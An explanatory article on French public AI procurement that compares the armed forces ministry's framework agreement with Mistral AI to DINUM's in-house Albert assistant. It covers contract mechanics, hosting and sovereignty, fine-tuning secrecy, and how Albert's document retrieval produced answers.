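# Mistral's French defence agreement and Albert, the French administration's AI: what the comparison shows about public procurement

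## The January 2026 comparison and the systems it concerns

On 8 January 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, AI that reads and writes text. A framework agreement (*accord-cadre*) is a public contract that fixes the supplier, scope and terms for a set period, during which the buyer places individual orders. This one gives the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models, software and services, according to Marchandon in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

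Some press commentary, including an article on the French site Mac4ever, contrasted the news with the troubles of Albert, the generative AI that the state had built for its civil servants. Other coverage did not make this comparison. Marchandon, writing for Reuters, mentions no civil project, and TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* gives the company's commercial rise as background, citing a million downloads of its chat assistant in two weeks, an alliance with the German defence start-up Helsing, and work for a Singaporean security agency.

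The comparison contains three claims. The wording below is not Mac4ever's, and nothing in this account draws on the text of that article.

1. The armed forces bought their AI, while the civil administration built its own.
2. Buying worked and building failed.
3. The French state has no coherent way of acquiring AI.

Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. A ministry can sign a contract and get nothing useful from it. A tool built in-house can fail because the money ran out, the underlying model was weak or nobody trained the staff, and none of these is an argument against building in-house. A state in which one ministry buys while another builds may be doing so deliberately, since a naval planner and a clerk who answers questions about housing benefit have different needs.

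### Mistral, AMIAD, DINUM and Albert

Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. The company sells access to its models, a chat assistant called Le Chat and, increasingly, installation of its technology on customers' premises. According to Szczepanski's *Mistral AI* (2026), the company's models are less powerful than those of the industry's leaders, so it competes on integration, local deployment and control over data. Investors seem to find this approach persuasive. In June 2026 Mistral was in funding talks at a valuation of €20 billion, according to The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*.

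AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's agency for defence AI, steers the agreement. The ministry created it on 1 May 2024 and placed it directly under the minister. AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* describes its job as turning experiments into robust tools that the forces can use. AMIAD and Mistral had already signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2025, which the ministry presented as a step towards a strategic partnership.

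DINUM, the interministerial digital directorate, is a service of the Prime Minister that steers the state's civil IT. It draws up the state's digital strategy and runs its own products, including FranceConnect, which citizens use to log in to public services, and Tchap, a messaging service for officials. It is small for that job. According to a hearing transcript published by the Assemblée nationale, DINUM has 250 staff at three sites and a budget of about €55 million.

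Albert is the name DINUM gave to its generative AI work. It began as an assistant for public servants and later became a shared service for developers, the Albert API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). In an early press release, DINUM described the assistant as sovereign, free and open, "créé par et pour des agents publics" (created by and for public servants), and announced its deployment in France services, the network of local counters where people get help with administrative procedures. In its report on 2024, DINUM counted eight AI products developed with its incubator, including "Albert MFS". A claim that "Albert failed" should therefore specify whether it means the assistant, the shared service or the whole programme.

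### The four layers of a system

Suppose a clerk at one of those counters asks an assistant whether a visitor qualifies for a benefit. The clerk types the question into an application, which adds hidden instructions and often passages from official documents. The application sends all of this to a second piece of software, which holds the model in the memory of specialised chips, queues requests from many users and runs each one through the model. The model generates its answer one word fragment at a time, and the application displays it, perhaps with links to the documents. Both pieces of software run on machines that someone owns, powers and secures.

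That gives four layers, and an administration can make a different choice at each.

| Layer | What it does | Build | Reuse | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns a request into text | Train a model of one's own | Download an existing model | Pay for a developer's commercial model |
| Serving software | Runs the model and answers requests from other programs | Write it in-house | Install open-source software such as vLLM | Pay for access to the developer's API |
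| Application | Gives staff a screen, a login and document search | Develop it in-house | Adopt another administration's tool | Subscribe to an assistant such as Le Chat |
| Hosting | Supplies machines, power and network | Equip a data centre | Share another ministry's machines | Rent from a cloud provider |

French administrations combine options from these columns. In February 2026 Amue, an agency that pools IT services for universities, presented its members with a trial of Mistral's services. The offer, described in Amue's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026), included the assistant Le Chat and API access to a model, Mistral Medium 3.1. A university that takes only the API buys the model and the serving software but still has to develop or find an application, which Le Chat would include.

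The finance ministry and DINUM made a different arrangement, in which one company supplied the models and another the hosting. Under their administrative agreement, the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), DINUM was to test Mistral's commercial models in various digital products until June 2026, on dedicated machines from the cloud provider Outscale.

Albert is also a mixture. DualMedia's *Albert*, a popular guide rather than a technical source, calls it a large language model but also says it relies on Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, and on models from Mistral. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the list of models is right, DINUM built the upper part of Albert and reused other organisations' models to generate the text. The state has also sought outside suppliers for the shared service. ActuIA's *GenAI* reports a call for expressions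 of interest open to any legal entity in the European Union, from software publishers to start-ups and associations. The winning products would join the technologies behind the Albert API.

This matters for judging Albert or the Mistral agreement, because a fault in one layer shows up in another. A wrong answer may come from a weak model or from an application that found an outdated document and passed it on. A slow answer may result from too few chips. Before blaming a bad result on the decision to build, one has to know that the administration built the layer at fault.

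### Open-weight and proprietary models

The choice between reusing and buying a model depends on what its developer releases. A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and suitable machines can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download. A ministry that downloads them can run the model on a closed network, keep the same version for years and train it further on its own documents. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", because developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data to themselves, and some attach licences that restrict use.

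In a recent French case, Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights for 27 October, according to Boero's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA* (2026) reported the release on 29 October. Rakt's *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (2026) welcomed a tool that finds and repairs software flaws and that nobody can unplug. That is fair for the weights themselves, because once a ministry has its copy, no supplier or foreign government can switch it off remotely.

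Open weights remove the dependence on the model's developer but not the dependence on hardware. Mistral Large 4 has 1,000 billion parameters. The weights alone fill about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, and about two terabytes at two bytes, a common precision. Only a group of high-end AI chips working together can hold that much, and the leading designer of such chips is Nvidia, an American company.

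A proprietary model is one that a customer can use only under a commercial contract with its developer. Usually the model stays on the developer's servers and the customer sends questions to them. The developer can also install the model on machines the customer chooses, so the data need not leave them. In both cases, the customer loses the right to use the model when the contract ends. But the developer can handle the updates and repairs, which a user of open weights has to organise alone.

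Mistral offers both open-weight and proprietary models. Mistral Large 4 is open-weight, while the finance ministry and DINUM arranged to test proprietary models. Knowing that an administration uses Mistral is therefore not enough to judge how freely it could leave. The January comparison is also less clear if DualMedia is right that Albert already ran partly on Mistral's models. Some of what commentators treated as a choice between Mistral and Albert would then be a choice between two ways of using Mistral.

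### SecNumCloud and the word "sovereign"

SecNumCloud, which concerns only hosting, is a qualification that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants to cloud services fit for sensitive data. A provider obtains it for a particular service, not for the whole company, after an audit of areas including access control, encryption, staff and physical security. Since 2022, ANSSI has also required qualified services to shield their customers' data from laws outside the European Union, partly through conditions on where the provider has its seat and who owns it. Without such conditions, an American court could order an American provider to hand over data stored in Paris, and good encryption at the data centre would not change the provider's legal position.

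The SecNumCloud qualification gives no information about the model. A proprietary model hosted on a SecNumCloud service remains proprietary, and a model that invents answers will still invent them there. A ministry can also keep control of its data without SecNumCloud by using its own machines. The armed forces chose something close to this. By Mistral's own account in Marchandon, its tools are to run on French state infrastructure.

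French officials usually use the word "sovereign" to cover all of this. According to The Next Web, the government calls a tool sovereign if the French control both its development and its hosting, which rules out a service hired from an American company. An assistant that runs Meta's Llama on a French ministry's servers meets the hosting condition but not the development one, because Meta built the model. How serious this is depends on which risk is considered. Meta cannot recall weights that DINUM has already downloaded, so the immediate risk is small. But DINUM has no say in whether Meta will publish a successor, and models become outdated quickly.

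### How the claims look layer by layer

The division between armed forces that bought AI and civil servants who built it was already out of date when the commentary appeared. In early 2025 the armed forces ministry had opened a generative AI platform, GenIAl, to all its civilian and military staff. A data and AI centre in the ministry's administrative secretariat developed it in-house with the armed forces staff and the defence procurement directorate, according to the Ministère des Armées at the launch. On the civil side, the finance ministry and DINUM had settled their test of Mistral's proprietary models by November 2025. That same month France and Germany announced plans to form a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP for their public administrations, with binding agreements to follow by mid-2026, according to TechRepublic. Both sides built and bought, so the claim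 holds only as a difference of emphasis, since the best-known civil project was built in-house and the best-known military one was a contract.

In January, nobody could have known whether buying had worked. According to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*, the ministry had notified Mistral of the award on 16 December 2025, which was 23 days before the announcement. The earlier memorandum had given the two sides time to work together, but it was not a result either. By the autumn, Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, could list some uses: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon. This list shows that people are trying the tools, but not that contracts get written faster or better.

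Evidence of that kind takes months to gather, and the civil administration has produced some. In the release that introduced Albert, DINUM gave figures for a separate AI tool that helped public services reply to users. After two months, the average response time had fallen from seven days to three, and 70% of the staff involved viewed the tool favourably. The services had volunteered, which probably made the results look better, but the release at least gave response times from before and after the tool was introduced. In December 2025, DINUM began testing the Assistant IA, a chat assistant with a Mistral model. Its evaluation by the state's directorate for public transformation (DITP, 2026) ran until June 2026. A fair comparison between Albert and the military agreement would need similar figures for both, on similar tasks and with costs included, but in January commentators had only a disappointing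 product and a signed agreement to compare.

The claim that the state lacks a coherent approach has better support, though not from the contrast between Mistral and Albert. Three state inspectorates reported in April 2026 that the adoption of AI in French administrations was recent, varied and "often poorly coordinated" (IGAS, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*). They also found civil servants using consumer chatbots without permission or oversight (known as shadow AI), which suggests that official tools were not reaching people who wanted them. A member of parliament had raised a similar concern in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, noting that ministries had run many experiments and asking how the government meant to extend them to local state offices and public agencies and to train the staff.

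However, poor coordination in how ministries use AI does not necessarily mean that they buy it incoherently. A shared API and a common call for suppliers are both attempts to stop each ministry from buying separately, and DINUM's agreement with the finance ministry let two administrations test the same supplier's models together. Whether these attempts amount to a policy depends on who has the authority and money to make other ministries follow, and a directorate with 250 staff may have little of either.

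## How the armed forces' agreement with Mistral works

Unlike DINUM, AMIAD does not have to persuade other ministries to follow it, because it buys for a single ministry and reports directly to the minister. Its work with Mistral began well before the contract. On 29 January 2025 the agency's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told the Assemblée nationale at his first hearing there that AMIAD had set up a partnership with the company, according to the transcript, *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025).

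### From the memorandum to the award

On 4 March 2025 Rondepierre signed a memorandum of understanding with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist and co-founder, at the opening of AMIAD's research centre on the campus of the École polytechnique, an engineering school south of Paris.

The memorandum covers joint research and the "industrialisation" of certain products for French defence, according to the ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025). The research is on robotics, automation, multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and embedded models (which run inside a vehicle or device instead of a data centre). Industrialisation means turning a working demonstration into a product with the security approval, updates and support that thousands of users need. The release contains no amount for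 the work with Mistral and no product name. A memorandum of this kind normally records the parties' intentions without obliging anyone to buy, so the ministry still needed a contract.

Rondepierre had said in January that if a company could supply a product of the right quality, at the right price and in time, he saw no reason to have his own staff develop it. Mistral also appealed to him because it had French roots and an international reputation. In return, the company could tell other customers that it worked for the armed forces, and it gained experience with satellite and hyperspectral images, which he said few of its clients worked on. Hyperspectral images record many narrow bands of light and can help identify what a surface is made of. But he did not want Mistral to become a defence company, because that would draw it away from its main business. On this reasoning, AMIAD buys where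 the market meets its conditions and builds where it does not, so its purchase from Mistral is not evidence of whether building works.

The contract came nine months after the memorandum and lasts three years, according to Army Recognition. It took effect on notification, when a public buyer sends the signed contract to the winner. If the three years run from that date, 16 December 2025, the agreement expires in December 2028.

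Three public bodies outside the ministry's own services can use the agreement: the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the aerospace research office (ONERA) and the navy's hydrographic and oceanographic service (SHOM), which makes sea charts. Each is a separate legal entity, and procurement law allows only buyers identified at the outset to order under a framework agreement, which probably explains why the announcement listed them. DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) adds that the agreement gives access to Mistral's scientific teams as well as its models and products.

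Access under the agreement means a right to order, so the CEA's place on the list does not show that anyone uses Mistral's models for its nuclear warhead work. Rondepierre had told parliament that AI for nuclear deterrence required a capability inside the ministry. Army Recognition suggests that SHOM could use the tools to process hydrographic data and that army staffs could use them to translate manuals or search maintenance records. The article presents the army uses as an inference from the contract's scope and Mistral's product range, not as a ministry announcement.

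### Minimums, ceilings and orders

Signing a framework agreement settles the supplier but spends no money. The buyer spends through individual orders, in one of two forms.

A buyer uses a purchase order (*bon de commande*) for needs that the framework already describes and prices. The buyer states a quantity and a delivery date, and the supplier delivers without further negotiation. If the buyer could not specify a need at the start, it uses a follow-on contract (*marché subséquent*). When several companies hold the framework, they compete for that contract. When only one does, the buyer asks it for an offer within the terms already agreed.

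Many frameworks combine purchase orders and follow-on contracts. A defence notice on TED, the EU's online register of public tenders, concerns inertial units, which track a vehicle's movement without satellite signals. The buyer planned to use purchase orders for additional units and preventive maintenance, and follow-on contracts for repairs and for studies that it could not yet define. An AI framework could do the same. Licences for a chat assistant have a price per user, so a purchase order is enough. Adapting a model to sonar recordings would call for a follow-on contract, because nobody can price the work before looking at the recordings.

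Two amounts limit the total value of orders. The minimum is the amount the buyer guarantees to order. If it orders less, the supplier can claim compensation for lost profit. The maximum, or ceiling, is the most the buyer can order without starting a new procedure. Some contracts have no minimum, so the buyer may order nothing. Ceilings vary widely. A framework for legal advice in Paris, published by BOAMP (2026), the French bulletin of public tenders, has a ceiling of €500,000, while one for helicopter spare parts, published on TED, has a ceiling of €201.25 million.

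A framework agreement's ceiling can be far higher than actual spending. Suppose a ministry signs a three-year framework with an AI company, with a minimum of €3 million and a ceiling of €60 million. **These figures are invented and are not estimates of the Mistral agreement.** A newspaper would probably report a "€60 million contract", but on the day of notification the ministry has committed to only €3 million.

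In the first year, the ministry places purchase orders for 5,000 assistant licences at €200 each (€1 million), installation on one internal network (€0.9 million) and training (€0.2 million). It also signs a €1.5 million follow-on contract to adapt a model to its maintenance records, bringing the total to €3.6 million. Demand then grows, and the ministry places orders worth €5.4 million in the second year and €6 million in the third.

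| Invented example | Total ordered so far | Share of the €60 million ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| On notification | €0 (€3 million guaranteed) | 0% (5% guaranteed) |
| End of year one | €3.6 million | 6% |
| End of year two | €9 million | 15% |
| End of year three | €15 million | 25% |

Even this fairly successful contract uses only a quarter of its ceiling. Suppose instead that the tools disappoint and the ministry stops after ordering €1.2 million, which is €1.8 million short of the minimum. If the company would have made a 20% profit on the missing orders, the ministry owes it about €360,000 and spends €1.56 million in total, or 2.6% of the ceiling.

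Buyers have good reason to set ceilings high, because they pay nothing for an unused margin, whereas a ceiling that is too low forces them to run a new procedure just when a tool has become popular. A framework open to all three armed services, the ministry's directorates and several research bodies needs a particularly wide margin, because nobody knows how many of them will order. For the Mistral agreement, even a published ceiling would therefore be a poor guide to spending, and the minimum and the orders would be much more informative.

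### What the ministry has not disclosed

Army Recognition notes that the ministry did not disclose the agreement's value. It is also unclear whether other companies could compete. Neither Marchandon nor Army Recognition mentions a call for tenders, a rival bidder or a legal ground for choosing Mistral directly. There may still have been competition, since short news reports often leave out such details.

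Defence buyers have more freedom than civil ones. The EU regulates their purchases through a separate law, Directive 2009/81/EC, which France has written into Book III of the relevant part of its public procurement code. The directive covers military equipment and sensitive purchases that involve classified information. Defence buyers can routinely negotiate with bidders once they have published a notice, while civil buyers usually have to justify negotiating. Defence buyers can also require security clearances and guarantees of supply in a crisis, and their framework agreements can last seven years instead of the usual four. TED's *Fourniture d'un système de communication pour le combattant débarqué et prestations associées* is a typical case, a negotiated procedure for infantry communications equipment leading to a framework agreement with a single supplier.

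The scope and content of this regime are still changing. In April 2026 a parliamentary committee adopted *Amendement N°DN486* (Thiériot and Chenevard, 2026), which would add certain private-law bodies to those that can award defence and security contracts. IRIS (2026), a French think tank on international affairs, treats the 2009 European directive as a law that the people applying it never fully accepted. It argues that reforming it makes sense only as part of an industrial policy that favours European suppliers.

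Under the directive, a ministry can also choose a supplier without competition if it has one of the accepted reasons. The ministry awarded the helicopter framework on TED directly to Airbus Helicopters because it considered the company the only possible source of the parts, for technical reasons and because of exclusive rights. In another case, after a tender failed, a defence buyer negotiated a framework with a ceiling of €7 million with one company, AART Electronics, without a new call for competition (BOAMP, 2025).

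The argument used for Airbus could fit Mistral if the ministry described its need as access to Mistral's proprietary models, which only Mistral can license. But if it described a need for a capable language model on French machines, other companies could have installed one, perhaps an open-weight model from another developer. A published award notice would normally show the procedure and any reason for a direct award, although defence buyers may withhold details that would harm security.

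EU law contains an even wider exception, which allows a state to set aside the normal purchasing rules where its essential security interests require it. On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defence AI as such an interest, according to the ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). She expected the decision to cut the time for some purchases from months to weeks and to bring in start-ups faster, and she asked AMIAD to implement it. The designation came six months after the Mistral award, so it cannot have been the basis for it. It also covers only AI built into systems for using or suppressing force, such as software that steers an armed robot, so it would probably exclude an assistant that drafts documents.

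### AMIAD's engineers and buyers

Rondepierre told parliament that for the past few decades the ministry had mostly relied on outside companies for this kind of work. AMIAD exists partly to reverse that. Its staff can make a product themselves, have a partner make it, or make it jointly with the partner. Joint work matters more to the ministry than it would to a civil buyer, because the ministry cannot simply send its confidential data to a supplier.

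The agency had 105 people at Bruz, near Rennes, on 1 January 2025. About fifty of them were experts it had taken over from existing teams. It planned to have 300 experts by the end of 2026, and AASSDN's March 2026 profile still gave 300 recruits as the aim. Rondepierre wanted about a tenth of the staff to be serving military personnel, who would spend two or three years at the agency and then take what they had learned back to the forces. He set civilian pay using DINUM's salary guidelines. He said the salaries did not match those in the private sector, but that pay was no longer an obstacle to hiring.

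The buying side looks more modest. The ministère des Armées' job advertisement *Acheteur marchés publics F/H* says that AMIAD has its own purchasing team but also depends on buyers elsewhere who work on its behalf. The post starts in January 2027 and is for someone with up to five years' experience and a command of Book III. The recruit will help technical staff define their needs, award some contracts directly, and place orders under ministry-wide contracts and through central purchasing bodies. The advertisement does not mention Mistral, but these duties suggest how an order could work. A naval staff might ask for a planning tool. AMIAD's engineers would turn the request into a specification, a buyer would place the order, and someone would check the delivery before the state paid. If the specification were poor, the ministry would get the wrong tool, however efficient the framework.

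AMIAD does not control all of the ministry's AI. According to the trade union federation FNTE-CGT (2026), much of the money and many of the large programmes remain with the defence procurement directorate, the DGA, which buys weapons and is setting up its own data and AI service centre. This division matters most for AI inside weapons. Rondepierre said in the Assemblée nationale hearing that to put an algorithm into a submarine or an aircraft, the state has to bring together a young AI company and the large manufacturer responsible for the whole machine. A framework agreement with Mistral is of little help if the manufacturer's system is closed. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the DGA is reviewing its standard contract clauses so that manufacturers have to supply open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD.

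### Running and adapting the models on state machines

Besides promising to run its tools on French state infrastructure, Mistral undertook to fine-tune models on defence data, in the statement that Marchandon quotes.

In this kind of deployment, the developer delivers a copy of the model's weights and the serving software, and the ministry's technicians install both on machines inside its network. Updates arrive as files, which the ministry can inspect before installing, and Mistral's engineers cannot see how people use the model unless the ministry gives them access. To have this control, the ministry takes on work that the developer would otherwise do. It has to supply the chips, keep the service running and approve each version for its network's level of secrecy.

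Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of specialised examples. Suppose the navy wants a model that turns maintenance reports into a standard list of faults. Staff collect several thousand old reports and pair each with the list an expert would write. The software runs the model on each report, compares the output with the expert's list and slightly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the difference. Engineers then test the model on reports that were not used in training. Often they leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small number of added weights, which takes much less computing power.

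Fine-tuning creates a secrecy problem that document search does not. An application that looks up documents can check a user's clearance before it retrieves a passage. A fine-tuned model retains traces of its training material in its weights, and a user who asks the right question may get some of it back. The ministry therefore has to treat the model as at least as secret as the most sensitive material used to train it. A model trained on both intelligence reports and supply records could be too secret for most of the supply staff to use. In January 2025, Rondepierre said the ministry's secrecy rules were still designed for paper kept in safes, while its data sat in separate compartments with different classifications. He said his main challenge that year was finding technical ways to combine data from these compartments.

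The other constraint was computing power. He said that retraining a large language model for defence purposes would have occupied the ministry's entire existing machine. Retraining a foundation model takes far more computation than limited fine-tuning, but the remark shows how little capacity the ministry had for many projects at once.

A new supercomputer, Asgard, was meant to relieve this. The ministry announced its purchase from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Orange in October 2024. It planned to install the machine at Mont-Valérien, a fort just west of Paris, by the end of 2025, about when it notified Mistral of the award. Rondepierre explained in an interview with the ministère des Armées that Asgard would provide a large capacity for data classified as secret, which the ministry did not then have. So "French state infrastructure" describes where the machines are and who controls them,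 but not where their components come from. Rondepierre told parliament that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on the processors and that the ministry had to buy them through its partners.

### What AMIAD has done with Mistral so far

In October 2026 Alain Droniou, a technical deputy director at AMIAD, discussed the agency's projects with Thierry. The article lists three very different uses of Mistral: arms contracts, naval planning and the Pendragon robotic unit. A contract officer can read and correct a draft before anyone signs it, so a general-purpose assistant may be good enough. A plan for a naval mission has to account for fuel, weather and other ships, which a language model cannot reliably do alone. In a robotic unit, a mistake can move a machine before anyone has read the model's output.

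The uses may also be at different stages. The ministère des Armées counts more than 400 AI "use cases", ranging from simple ideas to systems already in service, according to its *L'IA enjeux de défense*. A use on AMIAD's list may therefore be a daily tool, a trial or an intention. Arcadia, a command and control system that involves Mistral, the defence electronics company Thales and the engine maker Safran, is still only planned. France has so far failed to get European funding for it because the project looked too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

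| Project | Mistral's role | Publicly known stage |
|---|---|---|
| GenIAl, the ministry's AI platform | None announced | In service since early 2025 |
| Drafting of arms contracts | Named as a use of the partnership | Extent of use unclear |
| Planning of naval missions | Named as a use of the partnership | Extent of use unclear |
| Pendragon robotic unit | Named as a use of the partnership | Project; role of the model unclear |
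| Arcadia command system | Member of the project | Plan, without EU funding so far |

So the only clear case of a general AI tool in service is the one the ministry built itself. AMIAD has also delivered specialised products that have no announced connection with Mistral. Rondepierre said that by January 2025 cyber defence staff were using its tools to look for faked images and influence campaigns, and the army had shown an anti-drone gun with aiming assistance during an exercise.

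### GenIAl, the ministry's own platform

GenIAl, or GenIAl.intradef in full, runs on Intradef, the ministry's internal network. The ministry's data and AI centre began working on it in 2022, according to *GenIAl.intradef*, an entry in the Bibliothèque des initiatives, an official catalogue of civil service projects. It launched in early 2025 after a trial of several months.

At the launch it offered a chat assistant, a summariser, a translator, and tools for transcribing speech and extracting text from images. The Ministère des Armées said it had adapted the chat model to military vocabulary and would keep improving it. The launch release does not identify the model this version was based on or give the number of users. "Available to all staff" refers to access, not actual use, and the release described a gradual roll-out.

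Judged by the four layers, GenIAl is only partly the ministry's own work. The ministry developed the application and adapted the model. The hosting combined an internal cloud, processors that the ministry had bought and Artemis.IA, a secure platform for running AI services. At the January 2025 hearing, a member of parliament pointed out that the ministry had entrusted Artemis.IA to Thales and Atos, and complained that the platform had yet to show concrete results. Rondepierre, who had designed the project in 2015, accepted the criticism and said the technology had probably not been mature enough at the time. He also defended the project, citing the ministry's chatbot as one of the things achieved since. An expensive platform that looked like a failure for years thus became part of the infrastructure for a tool available to the whole ministry, which is a reason not to write off public IT projects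 early.

GenIAl also overlaps with what the ministry can now buy. Mistral sells chat assistants and software that extracts text from scanned documents, and the framework covers both kinds of tool. The ministry could replace GenIAl with them, keep both, or keep GenIAl's interface and run it on a Mistral model. The last option would fit Rondepierre's rule of buying what the market does well, and it would preserve the connections to internal documents and user accounts that the ministry's developers had already built.

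There is little evidence that either GenIAl or the Mistral agreement has improved the ministry's work. Mistral AI's customer page *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (April 2026) repeats the memorandum's themes of research and industrialisation and reports no results. When Rondepierre argued in 2025 that his agency was on the right path, his main evidence was that it had hired fifty or sixty experts within a few months, which is a measure of resources. Olivier Aguillon of the armed forces staff said that officers should spend the time GenIAl saved them on the most demanding stages of planning, but the launch release gives no figure for time saved.

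## How Albert was built, where it was tried and what became of it

DINUM's engineers started on Albert in June 2023, the year after the armed forces ministry had begun work on GenIAl. Gabriel Attal, who was Prime Minister when the government presented Albert to the public, described how the project began in *Transformer l'Etat*, a speech at Sceaux, near Paris (Attal, 2024). He said that an engineer with nine years' experience in the private sector met DINUM's staff at a public service forum in April 2023 and wrote the first lines of code in June, and that eight colleagues worked on Albert with him.

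DINUM's *Rapport activité 2023* dates Albert's launch to 12 December 2023, but the government's press release of that day described a tool that DINUM was still developing. The government said DINUM would offer it in the coming months to volunteers among the France Services advisers, who staff the local counters. It promised personalised answers, visible sources and easy access for every administration.

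The release may also have caused some confusion about results. Besides the faster response times, it reported that about 1,000 volunteers had been using generative AI since October to answer online comments, that AI helped with half of the replies in the services taking part, and that 74% of users were satisfied with the answer. These figures all came from Services Publics+, a separate programme run by another directorate. But CMVRH's *L’Etat et l’IA* (2024), a set of training slides for ecology ministry staff, presented the programme simply as the generative AI trial launched by the state. A civil servant who had heard of only one state AI could easily have credited Albert with the results.

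### Other developers' models, DINUM's software

Seven months after Attal's speech, inspectors at the agriculture ministry described Albert in more technical detail, as a set of existing models that DINUM had specialised for administrative work (Dufour, Luccioni and Achille, 2024, *Analyse des impacts de l’intelligence artificielle sur les grands métiers du ministère*). The inspectors had interviewed two deputy heads of Etalab, DINUM's data and AI department, so their description is probably close to DINUM's own.

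The models were Llama 2, from Meta, and models from Mistral. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral released its first model that September, so the engineer in Attal's story cannot have been using either in June. He may have begun with the application, or tried it on some other model that DINUM later replaced. (Google has a language model called ALBERT, which appears in the inspectors' own glossary. It is older and unrelated.)

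DINUM then fine-tuned the models on material such as administrative fact sheets. Fine-tuning improves only one model, so when a better one comes out, the engineers have to repeat the work and the tests or use the new model without their adaptation. DualMedia's guide to Albert names Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. If both lists are right, DINUM replaced at least one of its base models within about a year.

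Fine-tuning seems to have become less important as a result. DINUM's director, Stéphanie Schaer, wrote in its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) that administrations now had access to the Albert API, which used the best open models in particular. Her description sounds more like a selection of other developers' models than a model of DINUM's own.

The software around the models was also a mixture, combining DINUM's own code with existing open-source software. DINUM wrote the back end of the France Services assistant, the part that searches documents and sends requests to the model. Its AI team, publishing as etalab-ia, opened the repository, *France services backend* (2024), on 7 February 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. To run the models, DINUM used vLLM, open-source serving software, and wrote its own code to deploy it, according to ecosystem.code.gouv.fr's *GitHub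 topics*, a catalogue entry for repositories connected with Albert.

In 2024, the simpler way for an administration to use Albert was to send requests to DINUM's servers, where everyone shared the same specialised chips. An administration with enough technical staff could instead install Albert on its own machines, which Dufour and colleagues recommended for strictly confidential work.

### One question from the counter to the answer

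Suppose a woman who has just moved house asks at a France Services counter whether she has to change the address on her *carte grise* (car registration certificate), and how long she has to do it. The adviser types the question into Albert.

Albert used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software first searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, then gives them to a language model with the question and an instruction to base its answer on them. Without these passages, the model would answer from what it had retained in training, which might be out of date or wrong. For the France Services assistant, the documents came from official sources such as Service-Public.fr, the state's information site on rights and procedures.

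Before anyone asks a question, staff or software divide the documents into short blocks, often single paragraphs. Each block has to make sense by itself. A sentence such as "you have one month to report the change" is useless if the heading that names the procedure is in another block, so Dufour and colleagues advise adding a little context to each one. An outdated page does more damage than a badly divided one, because the system can give an outdated rule even when every later step works correctly.

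A second, smaller model then turns each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Blocks on similar subjects get similar lists. When the adviser's question arrives, the same model turns it into an embedding too, and the software calculates how close it is to each block. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a block. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the magnitude of each embedding. A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The example uses invented embeddings of two numbers each, while real ones contain hundreds or thousands.

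| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the *carte grise* | (3, 4) | – |
| Changing the address on a registration certificate | (4, 3) | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Selling a used car | (5, 0) | 15 / 25 = 0.60 |
| Applying for a school grant | (4, −3) | 0 / 25 = 0 |

The software keeps the highest-scoring blocks, perhaps five of them. This method handles synonyms well: the official page may use only the formal term, *certificat d'immatriculation*, but a search by meaning should still find it. The method is worse at distinguishing between similar procedures, such as changing the address on a registration certificate and changing it on a residence permit. If the right block ranks sixth and the application passes on only five, the model will not receive it.

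The application then sends the model the question and the passages, with an instruction, for example, to answer only from those passages and cite them. The model writes by choosing words likely to come next. A 2024 report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, attributes "hallucinations", or invented statements, to this probabilistic method. Good passages make hallucinations rarer but do not rule them out. The model may still combine the deadline from one procedure with the fee from another, or add a condition that appears in neither.

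Finally, the adviser reads the draft, opens the linked source and tells the visitor that she has a month. This safeguard works only if the adviser does open the source, and it is tempting to skip that step when people are waiting and the answer on the screen is fluent. The agriculture inspectors' glossary calls this automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's recommendation over one's own analysis. France Services staff are also generalists who help with employment, health, pensions and taxes in the same morning, so they may be least able to spot a mistake in the areas where they most need help.

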